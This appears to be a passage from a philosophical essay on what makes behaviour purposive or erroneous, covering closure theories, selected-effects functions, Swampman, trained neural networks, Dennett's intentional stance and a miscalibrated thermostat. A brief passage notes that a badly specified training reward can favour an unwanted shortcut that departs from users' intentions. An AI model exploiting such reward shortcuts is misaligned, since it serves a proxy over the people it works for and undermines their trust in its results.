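The second reply gets the biology right, but if the self-maintaining system is the lineage, then the purpose of the swim upriver belongs to the lineage rather than to the salmon, which is more like one of the lineage's organs. Nahas raises this worry about the theory in general, because a circle of causes can be found at the wrong level. The reply also doesn't explain the hunger striker's goal, since the striker's death need not preserve any lineage and the cause may fail.

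Another approach gives actions norms of their own. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and Thomas Buhrmann argue that a habit can maintain itself, because doing something makes it easier to do again, and Barandiaran and Rama develop a similar idea about sensorimotor goals. This explains how a smoker can have a goal that is bad for her body. But Nahas objects that it gives actions strange goals. If you wave to a waiter, you want his attention, but on this account the goal would be to be able to wave again. The account also seems to assign the goal to the habit rather than the person. The clearest example of a self-maintaining action would then be something like alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand acts against her will, and that is nearly the opposite of what we mean by acting for a purpose.

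### Hammers and artificial hearts

Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, so Nahas grants that it may be unfair to test the theory on artefacts. But organisms make and use things too. A beaver's dam fits the theory well because it shelters the beavers, and it would fall apart if they stopped repairing it. In this respect it is rather like an organ outside the body.

A rock that someone picks up to hammer in a stake does not fit this view. It has a function while she is using it, but it existed before and will exist after she throws it away. Hammering may even break it sooner. Its function could explain why it is in her hand and not on the ground, but that is an explanation of its location. Calling it an explanation of the rock's existence confuses the two, as did the description of the stick in the river as self-maintaining.

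Knives cause a different problem. A knife exists because its maker foresaw that it would cut. This is a good explanation, but it relies on foresight, which the theory has not explained. Alternatively, a society might keep making knives because they are useful to it, which explains why the type persists but not why any particular knife does. Nahas thinks neither answer deals well with an artificial heart. It does the same job as a natural one, and it would be odd if it had its function for an entirely different reason.

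### Whether persisting is right

The most serious objection, which Nahas takes from the philosopher Luca Corti, is that norms do not follow from closure, even if everything said about closure is true. The imaginary cell disappears if its enzyme stops making fat. This shows that the cell depends on the enzyme, but not that the enzyme ought to make fat, just as the way a pilot light works does not imply that its gas ought to flow. To get an "ought", one would have to add that the cell's existence has value, which the definition of closure does not imply. Saying that the cell must act in order to survive only restates the dependence.

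A defender of this view could settle for a modest kind of norm, one internal to the system as the rules of chess are internal to chess. When bacteria infect a wound, one of their enzymes may be supposed to make a toxin, but saying so doesn't commit us to thinking it good that the bacteria survive.

The theory needs a reason to choose persistence as the standard, because parts of the cell also contribute to its eventual breakdown and could be sorted by how well they do that. A defender can reasonably answer that contributing to persistence helps explain why the parts are there, while contributing to breakdown does not. This difference is objective, but it is only a difference in what explains the parts' presence. A reductionist could accept the whole account, list closure alongside feedback as a physical fact about organisms, and say that "supposed to" is a convenient name for one kind of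 effect. Those who want more seem to need something like Jonas's claim that existence matters to the organism, but the scientific version of the theory was meant to do without his appeal to experience.

### The ecological account

Nahas prefers a theory that begins with behaviour. The philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda describe an agent by its goals, its repertoire (the things it can do) and its affordances (the opportunities and obstacles in its surroundings). They define agency as the capacity to select from the repertoire whatever suits the goal in the circumstances. They do not derive goals from anything more basic. Fulda compares goals to the viscosity of a fluid, which physicists can measure and use in explanations without mentioning molecules.

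An example from William James shows how such explanations work. Iron filings drawn to a magnet will press forever against a card placed in between, but Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, finds a way over it. If Juliet lived elsewhere, he would take a different route. His means depend systematically on his goal, and we explain the climb by showing that the goal required it. Walsh argues that this explanation is genuine but not causal, so the goal does not have to be a past or future cause.

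The account can accommodate salmon, which die after spawning, because it allows goals that do not serve survival. If a salmon leaps one obstacle and swims around the next, spawning is its goal, whatever happens to it afterwards. Nahas adds that an agent's goals fit together into a way of life, which it pursues over its whole life cycle. A salmon that dies after spawning has presumably completed its way of life rather than failed at it. Actions can also be judged by how well they serve a particular goal, and not only by whether they keep the agent alive.

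Nahas acknowledges that the ecological account assumes the goals and norms that the theory of closure tries to explain, and he quotes Bertrand Russell's remark about the advantages of "theft over honest toil". He also considers whether its explanations differ from equilibrium explanations. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes rare, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so the ratio moves back toward equality wherever it started. The end state explains the outcome here too, but nobody thinks the population has a goal.

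Machines make the difficulty worse. A torpedo that chases a ship also has a small repertoire and changes its means when the ship turns. Walsh and Fulda could answer that the torpedo has no affordances, because nothing in the sea is an opportunity for it. But while Larry Wright says we can simply see that a rabbit is fleeing, we cannot see in the same way that the torpedo has no affordances. If the rabbit is an agent and the torpedo is not, something other than the pursuit must make the difference, and the most obvious candidate is still that the rabbit has to keep itself alive.

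## The view that norms come from selection or training

The rabbit also has a history of selection, which the torpedo lacks. Its ancestors escaped foxes by running, and running spread among rabbits for that reason. On the historical view of norms, this kind of history determines what a trait is supposed to do. A heart is supposed to pump because pumping helped earlier animals leave offspring, so a heart that can't pump is defective and not merely different.

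### From teleonomy to selected effects

The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that his colleagues could describe behaviour as directed at an end without implying that the end caused it. They had been willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, later narrowed the word's meaning. By his 1974 definition, as Nahas reports it, a process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. Natural selection produces and modifies the genetic program over many generations, and an organism's cells follow it. Both men credited cybernetics, though Nahas argues that neither kept its most distinctive features.

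A program alone does not supply a norm. If a mutation changes the instructions and a heart grows with a hole in it, the cells have followed the changed program exactly. We can call the hole a defect only if some earlier version of the program sets the standard for this one.

Larry Wright's 1973 formula defines a thing's function by its history. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they are there because they pump, so pumping is their function. However, the formula also counts some effects that are not functions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) cites Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function.

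Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, the philosophers who developed the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s, held that a function requires a history of selection. A trait's function is its selected effect, meaning whatever ancestral versions of the trait did that made their bearers outreproduce rivals. Suppose that animals whose hearts pump more strongly leave 10% more offspring than the rest, and that both kinds of heart thump equally loudly. If the two kinds start out equally common, the stronger hearts outnumber the others by about 117 to 1 after fifty generations (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). Pumping is the heart's function because the difference in pumping explains this change. The gas leak had no rivals and left no copies, so on this view it has no function.

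This view handles several cases that were difficult for the self-maintenance view. Salmon that die after spawning and bees that die after stinging are doing what they are supposed to do, because selection favours helping offspring and relatives as well as surviving. The flatworm's second head is an error even if the worm eats well, assuming that its ancestors thrived with one head. A part can also have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, although most sperm never reach one.

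The drawback of this view is that a selected effect need not be good for the organism. Some fruit flies carry a gene complex called Segregation Distorter, which disables the sperm that don't inherit it. It spread because it does this, so on this view it is supposed to disable up to half of a male's sperm, and that norm belongs more to the gene complex than to the fly.

### Selection within a lifetime

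Reading is too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain circuit for it. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, therefore drops the requirement that a trait help its bearer reproduce. Under this theory, a trait's activity is its function if that activity caused the trait to be retained when others were not. A young brain forms more synapses, the connections between nerve cells, than it keeps. If one survives at another's expense because it helps the child recognise letters, then it has that function.

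If retention alone were enough for a function, too many things would again have functions. Hard pebbles last longer on a beach than soft ones, but hardness has no function in a pebble. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, argues that functions require a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses meet this requirement because they compete for limited resources, but pebbles do not, since one pebble's hardness has little effect on the pebble beside it. Critics have attacked the requirement, and it does make a trait's function depend on facts about other members of the population.

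### Bacteria that swim the wrong way

The philosopher Fred Dretske made magnetic bacteria the standard example of an organism that errs even though its mechanism works. These bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals, and *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (Scientific American, 1981) explains that they reach the mud by swimming along the Earth's magnetic field lines. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims north also moves down, away from the surface water, where oxygen can harm it. In the Southern Hemisphere, swimming north would take it up toward the oxygen.

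If a northern bacterium swims at 100 micrometres a second where the magnetic field slopes at 60 degrees, it descends at 100 × sin 60°, or about 87 micrometres a second. If it is moved to a spot with the same slope in the southern hemisphere, it rises at the same speed. The angle between its heading and the field is zero in both places.

The crystals align the bacterium with the field passively, as a compass needle aligns, so strictly an equilibrium system steers it. But we can replace the crystals with a sensor, a comparator and a motor that keep the bacterium aligned with the field. The error signal would be zero all the way up, and nothing in the loop would detect that the bacterium was heading for danger.

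The historical account explains the error simply. Selection kept northward swimming because it led down, but here it leads up. No part is broken, so the failure is not a malfunction. This case supports Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, who deny that organisms' mistakes are just a kind of malfunction. L'Hôte (2009) counts the ability to explain misrepresentation among the main advantages of theories that base the content of mental states on evolutionary function.

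Someone who prefers Ashby's essential variables could also call the swim an error, because oxygen may kill the bacterium. But if the southern water is rich in oxygen and harmless, the swim is an error only by the historical standard, because the swimming still fails to do what selection kept it for. It isn't obvious that the historical verdict is better.

It is also unclear exactly what selection favoured. If it favoured following the magnetic field, the transplanted bacterium makes no mistake. Dretske recognised this and looked to learning for clearer cases of misrepresentation, but Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that learning does not provide them either.

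A frog that snaps at small black flying things raises the same problem. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out the philosopher Nicholas Shea's solution. Snapping became a stable habit because those things were mostly flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were small and black. Similarly, following a field line would not have helped a bacterium unless the line led somewhere better. That is a good reason to include the destination in the function, though following the field was still the means of getting there. In the south, the bacterium's magnet therefore still performs its function, but its swimming fails to.

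This view makes norms depend on a past that biologists can get wrong. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* describes a northern species that swims toward the opposite pole from the one the usual theory predicts, even in high oxygen. If biologists have misunderstood what the behaviour accomplishes, philosophers may have misidentified the error too.

### A creature with no past

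In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp while, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Its heart pumps as his did, but that heart doesn't descend from any earlier heart. If norms come from selection, pumping isn't something the heart is supposed to do, and it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped.

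Defenders mostly accept this. Butlin thinks it is right to deny that Swampman would be an agent at first, though learning could give it functions later. Millikan says she is proposing a theoretical definition for things that share an underlying nature, not analysing what we ordinarily mean by "function". Similarly, a chemist who defines water as H₂O needn't worry about an imaginary liquid that only looks like water.

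This is a fair defence of a definition, but Swampman is still a problem for a theory of norms. If its heart failed, it would clutch its chest, and a doctor would be right to treat it. Similar cases occur in nature. When a mutation first gives a bacterium an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic, the enzyme may save the bacterium's life, but on the historical view it has no function until selection has favoured it. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini contrast selected effects with the goal-contribution account, which defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival and reproduction. This avoids the delay, but the account then needs an explanation of where the goals come from.

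### Whether history explains anything

Davidson's heart and Swampman's have different histories but the same present structure, and they beat identically. A complete description of that structure would predict each beat, so the hearts' histories seem to add nothing to the explanation.

Dretske's theory of learning suggests a reply, which Butlin illustrates with a bird. The bird pecks at some red pellets while exploring and finds them good to eat. Its brain then connects a visual state that goes with red pellets to the movements of pecking. That connection explains why the bird pecks today. The brain has this connection and not another because the visual state went with red pellets in the past. A brain scan wouldn't show why the bird is wired to peck at red things, because the explanation lies in its past.

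So history does explain how the bird came to be built this way, but not how the resulting mechanism works. Feedback theorists already accept evolution and learning as causes, so they can give the same explanation in full without adding that the bird is now supposed to peck at red pellets.

### Whether a broken heart still counts

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, disputes the main advantage claimed for the theory, that it lets a defective trait keep its function. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If a heart must have that capacity to belong to the selected type, then a heart that can't pump is outside the type, and the type's norm doesn't apply to it. We could widen the type to include every heart, but selection did not favour all of them. Davies concludes that the theory can't account for malfunction in either case.

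The argument is weakest in cases of later damage. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed once had the capacity to pump, and the theory does not require it to keep that capacity to remain a heart.

Defenders of this view need a different reply for hearts that are defective from birth. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation, usually in the gene TBX5, can leave a hole in the wall between the heart's chambers. The heart still grows by nearly the same process as the ancestral hearts that pumped well. Defenders can count something as a heart if it has the right descent and developed by a similar process, which includes this heart but excludes a shapeless lump of tissue. This definition doesn't specify how similar the process must be, but most boundaries in biology are also vague.

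That lets a defective heart still count as a heart, but it doesn't show why hearts ought to do what their ancestors did. Davies also makes this objection. *Functions*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises his wider position, that we should explain away functional norms as our own informed expectations. We know how hearts have worked, so we expect the next one to pump and call it defective when it doesn't. We can use the historical theory to identify which expectations have a basis in selection, but it does not refute someone who thinks that functional norms are only expectations.

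### Networks shaped by training

An artificial neural network's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which training adjusts to improve a score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the functions relevant to representation can have sources other than biological evolution. Butlin likewise holds that training gives networks functions, because it keeps combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't.

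The usual training method calculates small changes to one network instead of choosing among many, so it may not meet Garson's requirement of a population. Butlin instead draws on Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. On Shea's account, the process that creates the norm is error correction, so the historical view is less opposed to cybernetics.

Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. An image classifier learns from the correct label for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. It has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new situation that its action helped to produce. One common method estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate in the direction of

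R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing, but picking up a coin behind it earns 10. Let γ be 0.9, start every estimate at zero, and let each correction be complete. On the first run the coin's estimate rises to 10 and the door's stays at 0. On the second run the door's correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system now opens the door because of where it leads, which for Butlin makes this an action with a goal.

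An engineer could train a second network on correct labels to copy every move the first one makes. Butlin says the copy isn't an agent, since its training wasn't sensitive to the consequences of its moves. This is Swampman's problem in a form that someone could build. It makes the charge of idleness harder to dismiss, because an opponent watching the two networks play would have no reason to treat them differently.

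Whether an answer is right or wrong can also depend on how the model was trained. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and a language model still answers "Warsaw". If training rewarded only predicting the next word in human text, the answer is a success, because people still write "Warsaw". The same answer is a failure if later training rewarded accuracy, as judged by human raters.

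It is less clear whether the second standard is accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that such fine-tuning directs a model's representations toward human beliefs rather than the world. Raters' beliefs are usually true, so training a model to match them usually favours accurate answers too, but if the raters all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney".

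### Whose functions these are

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that fine-tuning can select a model's internal states because they carry information about the world, and that the resulting standards may be "alien" to us. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu replies that the model borrows its connection to the world from human raters. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how the model differs from an ordinary feedback controller. An engineer also keeps a controller's settings because they guide successful behaviour, and in both cases a person judges the success.

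Selection from outside can't by itself disqualify the model. Droughts and predators selected our ancestors from outside, and shepherds bred sheepdogs for herding, yet herding seems to be something the dog does for itself. What training selects can also differ from what the trainer wanted, as when a badly specified reward favours an unwanted shortcut. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) holds that people impose an artefact's ends from outside, but also notes that training objectives may differ from users' actual intentions and that the resulting unwanted behaviour is not a malfunction. So a trained network has functions that are not simply its trainer's intentions, and Kryszak's controller does too, if its settings stayed because they worked.

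Training does not make success matter to the network. A heart's failure matters because the body depends on its pumping now, and the same would be true of Swampman's heart. If a network whose weights no longer change wrongly answers "Sydney" for years, it loses nothing, but the people who book flights on its advice do. That is a reason to suspect that the standard of success is theirs.

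## The view that purposes are assigned by observers and users

If a trained network's standard of success belongs to the people who rely on it, perhaps every system's standard belongs to someone who describes or uses the system. On this view, a state is right or wrong only relative to such a person. The 1943 definition is close to this view, since it requires only that behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

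The view has three main versions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that describing a system as having goals is justified if it successfully predicts the system's behavior. In second-order cybernetics, the observer is part of the system being described. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, held that a system's purpose is what it does. The three versions account for error quite differently.

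### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can use the design stance to tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but the method stops working if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

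When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. This works on people almost all the time, and it also works on chess computers and even thermostats. We can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way.

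By this standard, everything seems to have a purpose. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. The same reply mostly works for the marble in a bowl. But Dennett allows that the stance works a little even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as looking for the best way to ground, so he might have to grant the marble a very small degree of purpose rather than none.

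Usefulness also seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, and the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict us just as easily from physics alone. Dennett replies that such Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still miss a real pattern, because they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. So we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

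### From a thermostat to a person

A thermostat ranks low because little connects its internal states specifically to temperature. The same control box could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He sees no sharp line between the simple box and the elaborate one.

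The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes the stricter condition that talk of goals is justified only if it unites behaviours that no single mechanistic explanation covers. One circuit explains everything a simple thermostat does, so calling 20 °C its goal adds nothing. A cat may stalk a mouse, wait for it or cut off its escape, and "it is after the mouse" covers all of these. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is useful, but a less convincing test of whether the goal exists, since by this test the cat would lose its goal if a neuroscientist found one mechanism behind all its hunting.

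### Error as departure from a pattern

Under the intentional stance, an error is a departure from the pattern of rational behaviour that makes the system predictable. We start by assuming that an agent is perfectly rational and has true beliefs about whatever matters to it, then lower our expectations as necessary. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man who thinks there is a snake on the next barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

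Sometimes the pattern breaks down altogether. Dennett compares self-deception to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody can draw the correct wiring diagram. He thinks there may be no fact about exactly what a self-deceived person believes, although it is a fact that the case is indeterminate, and there are facts about why. The behaviour of the room at 17 °C fits two setpoints, so its setpoint may also be indeterminate until we look at the dial.

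Regular errors are harder to accommodate. Suppose a chess program always throws away its queen in one kind of position. Once we notice this, the move no longer departs from what we expect, but it is still a blunder because it loses games. Dennett therefore has to measure error against what a rational player would do, not against our best prediction.

But what is rational depends on the goal. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, and for people he begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. This brings back the question of what is good for a system. He could answer that we attribute these desires because they yield good predictions. But in the animal whose brainstem keeps its blood pressure dangerously high, the high pressure is the target that best predicts what the loop does, so predictive success alone gives us no reason to call that target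 wrong.

### The vending machine in Panama

Users can supply the standard of correctness that prediction leaves out. In later work, Dennett discussed a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. It also accepts certain Panamanian coins because they are so similar. In the United States, accepting one is a mistake. If a Panamanian drinks company then buys the machine to collect the local coins, accepting them is correct and accepting a quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

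Many philosophers would agree about the machine but insist that people are different, because what a person thinks doesn't depend on anyone's use for them. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about what people think. But he doesn't treat meaning as arbitrary, since the machine acquires its new standard when someone selects it for the new job. This brings him close to the historical view, particularly Millikan's.

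### The purpose for a system and the purpose in it

In a 1969 paper on extending the meaning of "goal", the British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished the purpose *for* a system from the purpose *in* it. The drinks machine example does not separate these. The purpose for a thermostat is the resident's comfort, while the purpose in it is to keep its sensor at 20 °C. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor can stay at 20 °C while the resident shivers, so the purpose in the thermostat is met but the purpose for it is not.

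Pask also distinguished "taciturn" systems from language-oriented ones. An observer has to discover or stipulate the goal of a taciturn system, and then treats that goal as the purpose for it. A language-oriented system can state its own goals, and anyone who speaks its language can ask it to adopt others. The distinction is useful, but it raises a problem for the claim that observers assign every purpose, because a purpose that an observer can *discover* in a system was presumably there before the observer looked.

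### Glanville's revision of "goal"

Ranulph Glanville gives the observer a much larger role. Second-order cybernetics took shape from about 1968, and its leading figure, Heinz von Foerster, contrasted the study of observed systems (first-order cybernetics) with the study of observing systems (second-order cybernetics). In *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, Glanville describes the first-order observer as standing outside and seeing a ship and a port as separate things. By connecting them, the observer generates the sense that the ship has a purpose. The second-order observer is inside the system and lacks the detached view from which system and goal looked separate. Glanville concludes that goals and purposes are characteristics of first-order systems only. He doesn't deny that a second-order system may have a goal, but he holds that we can never know whether it does.

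Glanville gives error an important place, even though the view that observers assign purposes seems to imply that nobody inside a system can tell when it is in error, since an error is a departure from a goal. In *A Cybernetic Musing*, he writes that cybernetics was the first subject to accept error instead of trying to exclude it, and that second-order understanding lets us learn from an error as well as correct it. He also adopts Pask's account of conversation, in which one person says something, and the other builds an understanding of it and offers that back. The first person compares the offer with what he meant and tries again if they differ.

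This is a good account of how people correct misunderstandings without an outside judge. It also counts against Glanville's claim about goals, because the speaker is inside the conversation and knows what he was trying to get across. Similarly, a helmsman is part of the system that steers the ship, and he usually knows which port he is heading for.

Glanville's argument about control has a similar weakness. A thermostat's switch turns the boiler on and off, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off. He infers that neither is really the controller and that controller and controlled are only roles. Causes do run both ways, but the two parts are not interchangeable, whoever is watching. If you turn the dial from 20 °C to 22 °C, the room ends up about two degrees warmer. If you install a boiler twice as powerful, the temperature stays about the same and the boiler runs for half as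 long.

### Beer's maxim

Beer's maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does", is well known in cybernetics. He used it in an address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). Taken literally, the maxim makes failure impossible, because whatever a system does is its purpose. If a heater burned out, for example, its purpose would become leaving the room cold.

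Beer seems to have meant the maxim more modestly, as a warning to investigators not to take an organisation's stated aims at face value. *POSIWID*, an essay named after the maxim's initials, quotes him as calling it a "better starting point" for understanding than familiar attributions of good intention. It also quotes his remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do.

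On this reading, the maxim concerns what a system does regularly. Suppose a train due at 8:00 arrives at 8:10 on nine days out of ten and at 8:40 on the tenth. We can call the 8:40 arrival a failure because the train usually does better, but we can't call the usual ten-minute delay a failure. Passengers certainly will call it one. *POSIWID* allows for their complaint by accepting that it is valid to ask whether a system does what it claims to do, but denies that this is the only question worth asking.

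Beer's claim that a system's purpose is what it does is sound advice, but it doesn't work as a definition, because some things constantly fail at what they are for. Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor never succeeded, but its purpose was to predict the paths of aircraft. Beer could say that this was only its designers' purpose, but then the purpose comes from the designers and not from what the device does.

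The maxim also doesn't determine which of a system's many effects is its purpose. A boiler warms the house, burns gas and earns money for the gas company. Jose (2022), in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or*, quotes Beer's remark that a good observer will impute the purpose from the system's actions. Jose adds that observers assign the purpose and decide where the system's boundaries are. The essay *POSIWID* uses the same maxim but holds that purposes arise within the system itself. It says that the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, with our grain as a by-product, and then questions whether "purpose" is the right word.

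Jose defines a system as a collection of variables that observers "purposefully select". That definition relies on observers already having purposes, so it can't explain what purposes are in general.

### Bedau's arguments against interest-relative goals

People who believe that observers assign purposes can answer the equilibrium problem quickly. They can say that a kidney has a goal and a marble in a bowl does not, because people take an interest in the state the kidney maintains. Bedau, who appeals to value to solve the problem, rejects this answer for three reasons.

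If goals depended on human interest, nothing could have had a goal before there were humans, not even a trilobite crawling toward food. Most goals also interest nobody. There are surely living things that no one has discovered or ever will, and they still have goals. Interest isn't enough to create a goal either. Someone who has bet money on whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl cares about the outcome, but that doesn't give the marble a goal.

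These arguments work against a view that requires an actual person to take an interest. Dennett requires only that the intentional stance would succeed *if* someone adopted it. Just as sugar was soluble before anyone stirred it into tea, a trilobite's movements could have fitted a pattern that an observer would have recognised. A hypothetical observer therefore answers Bedau's first two arguments. The answer to the third is that predictive success matters rather than interest. The woman who bet on the marble predicts its path no better by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom.

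The replies are good, but they reduce the observer's role to detection. If the pattern is there whether or not anyone looks, the goal is a fact about the system. Dennett accepts this and calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. Glanville and Jose could not accept it without giving up the idea that the observer makes the purpose.

Hypothetical *users* would not help, because almost anything could have almost any use. Someone could use a particular stone as a hammer, a doorstop or a weapon, but it does not have all those purposes while it lies on a beach. Purposes that come from use therefore need actual users. This is not a problem for artefacts such as vending machines, which did not exist before people did, but it is a problem for the trilobite, which had no users.

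Users also need purposes of their own. The resident sets the dial to 20 °C because she wants to be warm, and if that purpose also existed only because someone assigned it, we would have to ask who assigned it. Dennett argues that creatures who predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and each other. That may explain why the resident sees herself as having purposes, but a trilobite doesn't take that stance toward anyone, including itself. We have to go back to the hypothetical observer, who could predict that the trilobite will crawl toward food. The prediction would be just as good if the trilobite crawled in exactly the same way but starvation did it no harm.

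## Can a system be wrong by its own standard?

A heating system that holds a room at the wrong temperature is a simple test case. The thermostat with integral control is set to 20 °C, but its sensor reads 2 °C too high. Its running total of past error stops changing only when the sensor reads 20 °C, so the room settles at 18 °C with an error signal of zero.

Here the feedback causes the problem. When it is 5 °C outdoors, the room needs 15 units of heat to stay at 20 °C. If the heater supplied a constant 15 units, the room would stay at 20 even if the sensor drifted. With feedback, once the sensor has drifted to read 22 while the room is still at 20, the running total shrinks, and the heat falls to 13 units as the room cools to 18. The loop can cancel a draught because the sensor registers the draught's effect on the room, but it passes the sensor's bias on to the room in full.

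### Whose error it is

The resident wanted 20 °C, so the result is wrong by her standard, but it is harder to say that the thermostat has made an error. By the reductive definition in the opening section, the biased sensor is not a malfunction, because it does not make error signals larger or longer-lasting. A reductionist could measure the error from the room's true temperature instead, but would then need a reason to treat that temperature as the target. On Powers's theory, the loop controls its perception, which matches the reference exactly.

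The circuit does not determine whether the sensor or the dial's label is faulty. If the room's temperature is T and the sensor reads T + 2, the error signal is 20 − (T + 2), which equals 18 − T. A thermostat with an accurate sensor would produce the same signal if its maker had printed "20" on the dial where "18" belonged. Without the label, it would be a properly working thermostat set to 18.

We could give the thermostat a way to detect the fault, so that the error counts as an error by its own standard. Making its survival depend on a warm room would only repeat the case of the Homeostat's fuse.

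### Adding another sensor

Suppose a thermostat has an accurate sensor beside the biased one, but the biased one stays in control. In the 18 °C room, the biased sensor reads 20 °C and the accurate one reads 18 °C. A simple circuit can sound an alarm whenever the readings differ by more than a degree. This is real error detection, and engineers use similar comparisons to find faults in industrial plants.

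But the same pair of readings would occur if the room were at 20 °C and the new sensor read 2 °C low. The device registers 20 and 18 in both cases. With three sensors it could follow the majority. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are faulty is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the majority is safer than a single sensor. If two sensors come from the same bad batch, however, they will outvote the accurate one.

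The device could also check the readings against its heat supply. It is supplying 13 units on a 5 °C day, and the room loses 1 unit for every degree it is warmer than outside, so the room must be at 18 °C. But if someone has insulated the loft and the room now loses only 0.87 units per degree, the same 13 units would keep it at about 20 °C. Each check rules out some explanations by relying on an assumption that could be false.

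People's checks are limited in much the same way, since someone who doubts a thermometer can only look for another thermometer or some other sign. So these limits are not a good reason to deny that the thermostat can be wrong. A better reason is that nothing in the device determines that its readings should match the room's temperature. A sensor that always reads 2 °C high reliably indicates the temperature plus 2 °C, and it is a bad sensor because someone wants it to measure the temperature.

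### Fever and heatstroke

The human body can also hold an unusual temperature with no apparent error. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* (2026), a guide to teaching physiology, describes how this happens in fever. Immune signals lead the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate temperature, to produce prostaglandin E2. This acts on temperature-sensitive neurons and raises the target temperature from 37 °C to, say, 39 °C. A patient at 37 °C then feels cold, shivers and looks for blankets until the body reaches 39 °C.

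In heatstroke, the body gains heat faster than it can lose it. *Fever in Children* (2017) defines heatstroke as a core temperature of at least 40 °C with central nervous system dysfunction, caused by hot surroundings. The body's target temperature has not risen. *Temperature control in sepsis* (2023) explains that the hypothalamus is still working toward a normal temperature but is overwhelmed by the heat.

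Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, credit the physiologist Gordon with a way to tell forced changes in body temperature from regulated ones. A change is forced if the body works against it and regulated if the body works to bring it about.

| State | Body | Target | Error signal | Typical response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever beginning | 37 °C | 39 °C | +2 | Shivering |
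| Fever established | 39 °C | 39 °C | 0 | Neither shivering nor heavy sweating |
| Overheating | 39 °C | 37 °C | −2 | Sweating |

A doctor cannot tell the last two rows apart with a thermometer alone, but the difference matters for treatment. Best and Schwartz (2014), in *Fever*, explain that drugs such as paracetamol appear to work by opposing prostaglandins. They should therefore lower a raised target, but there is no reason to expect them to cool someone whose target is still 37.

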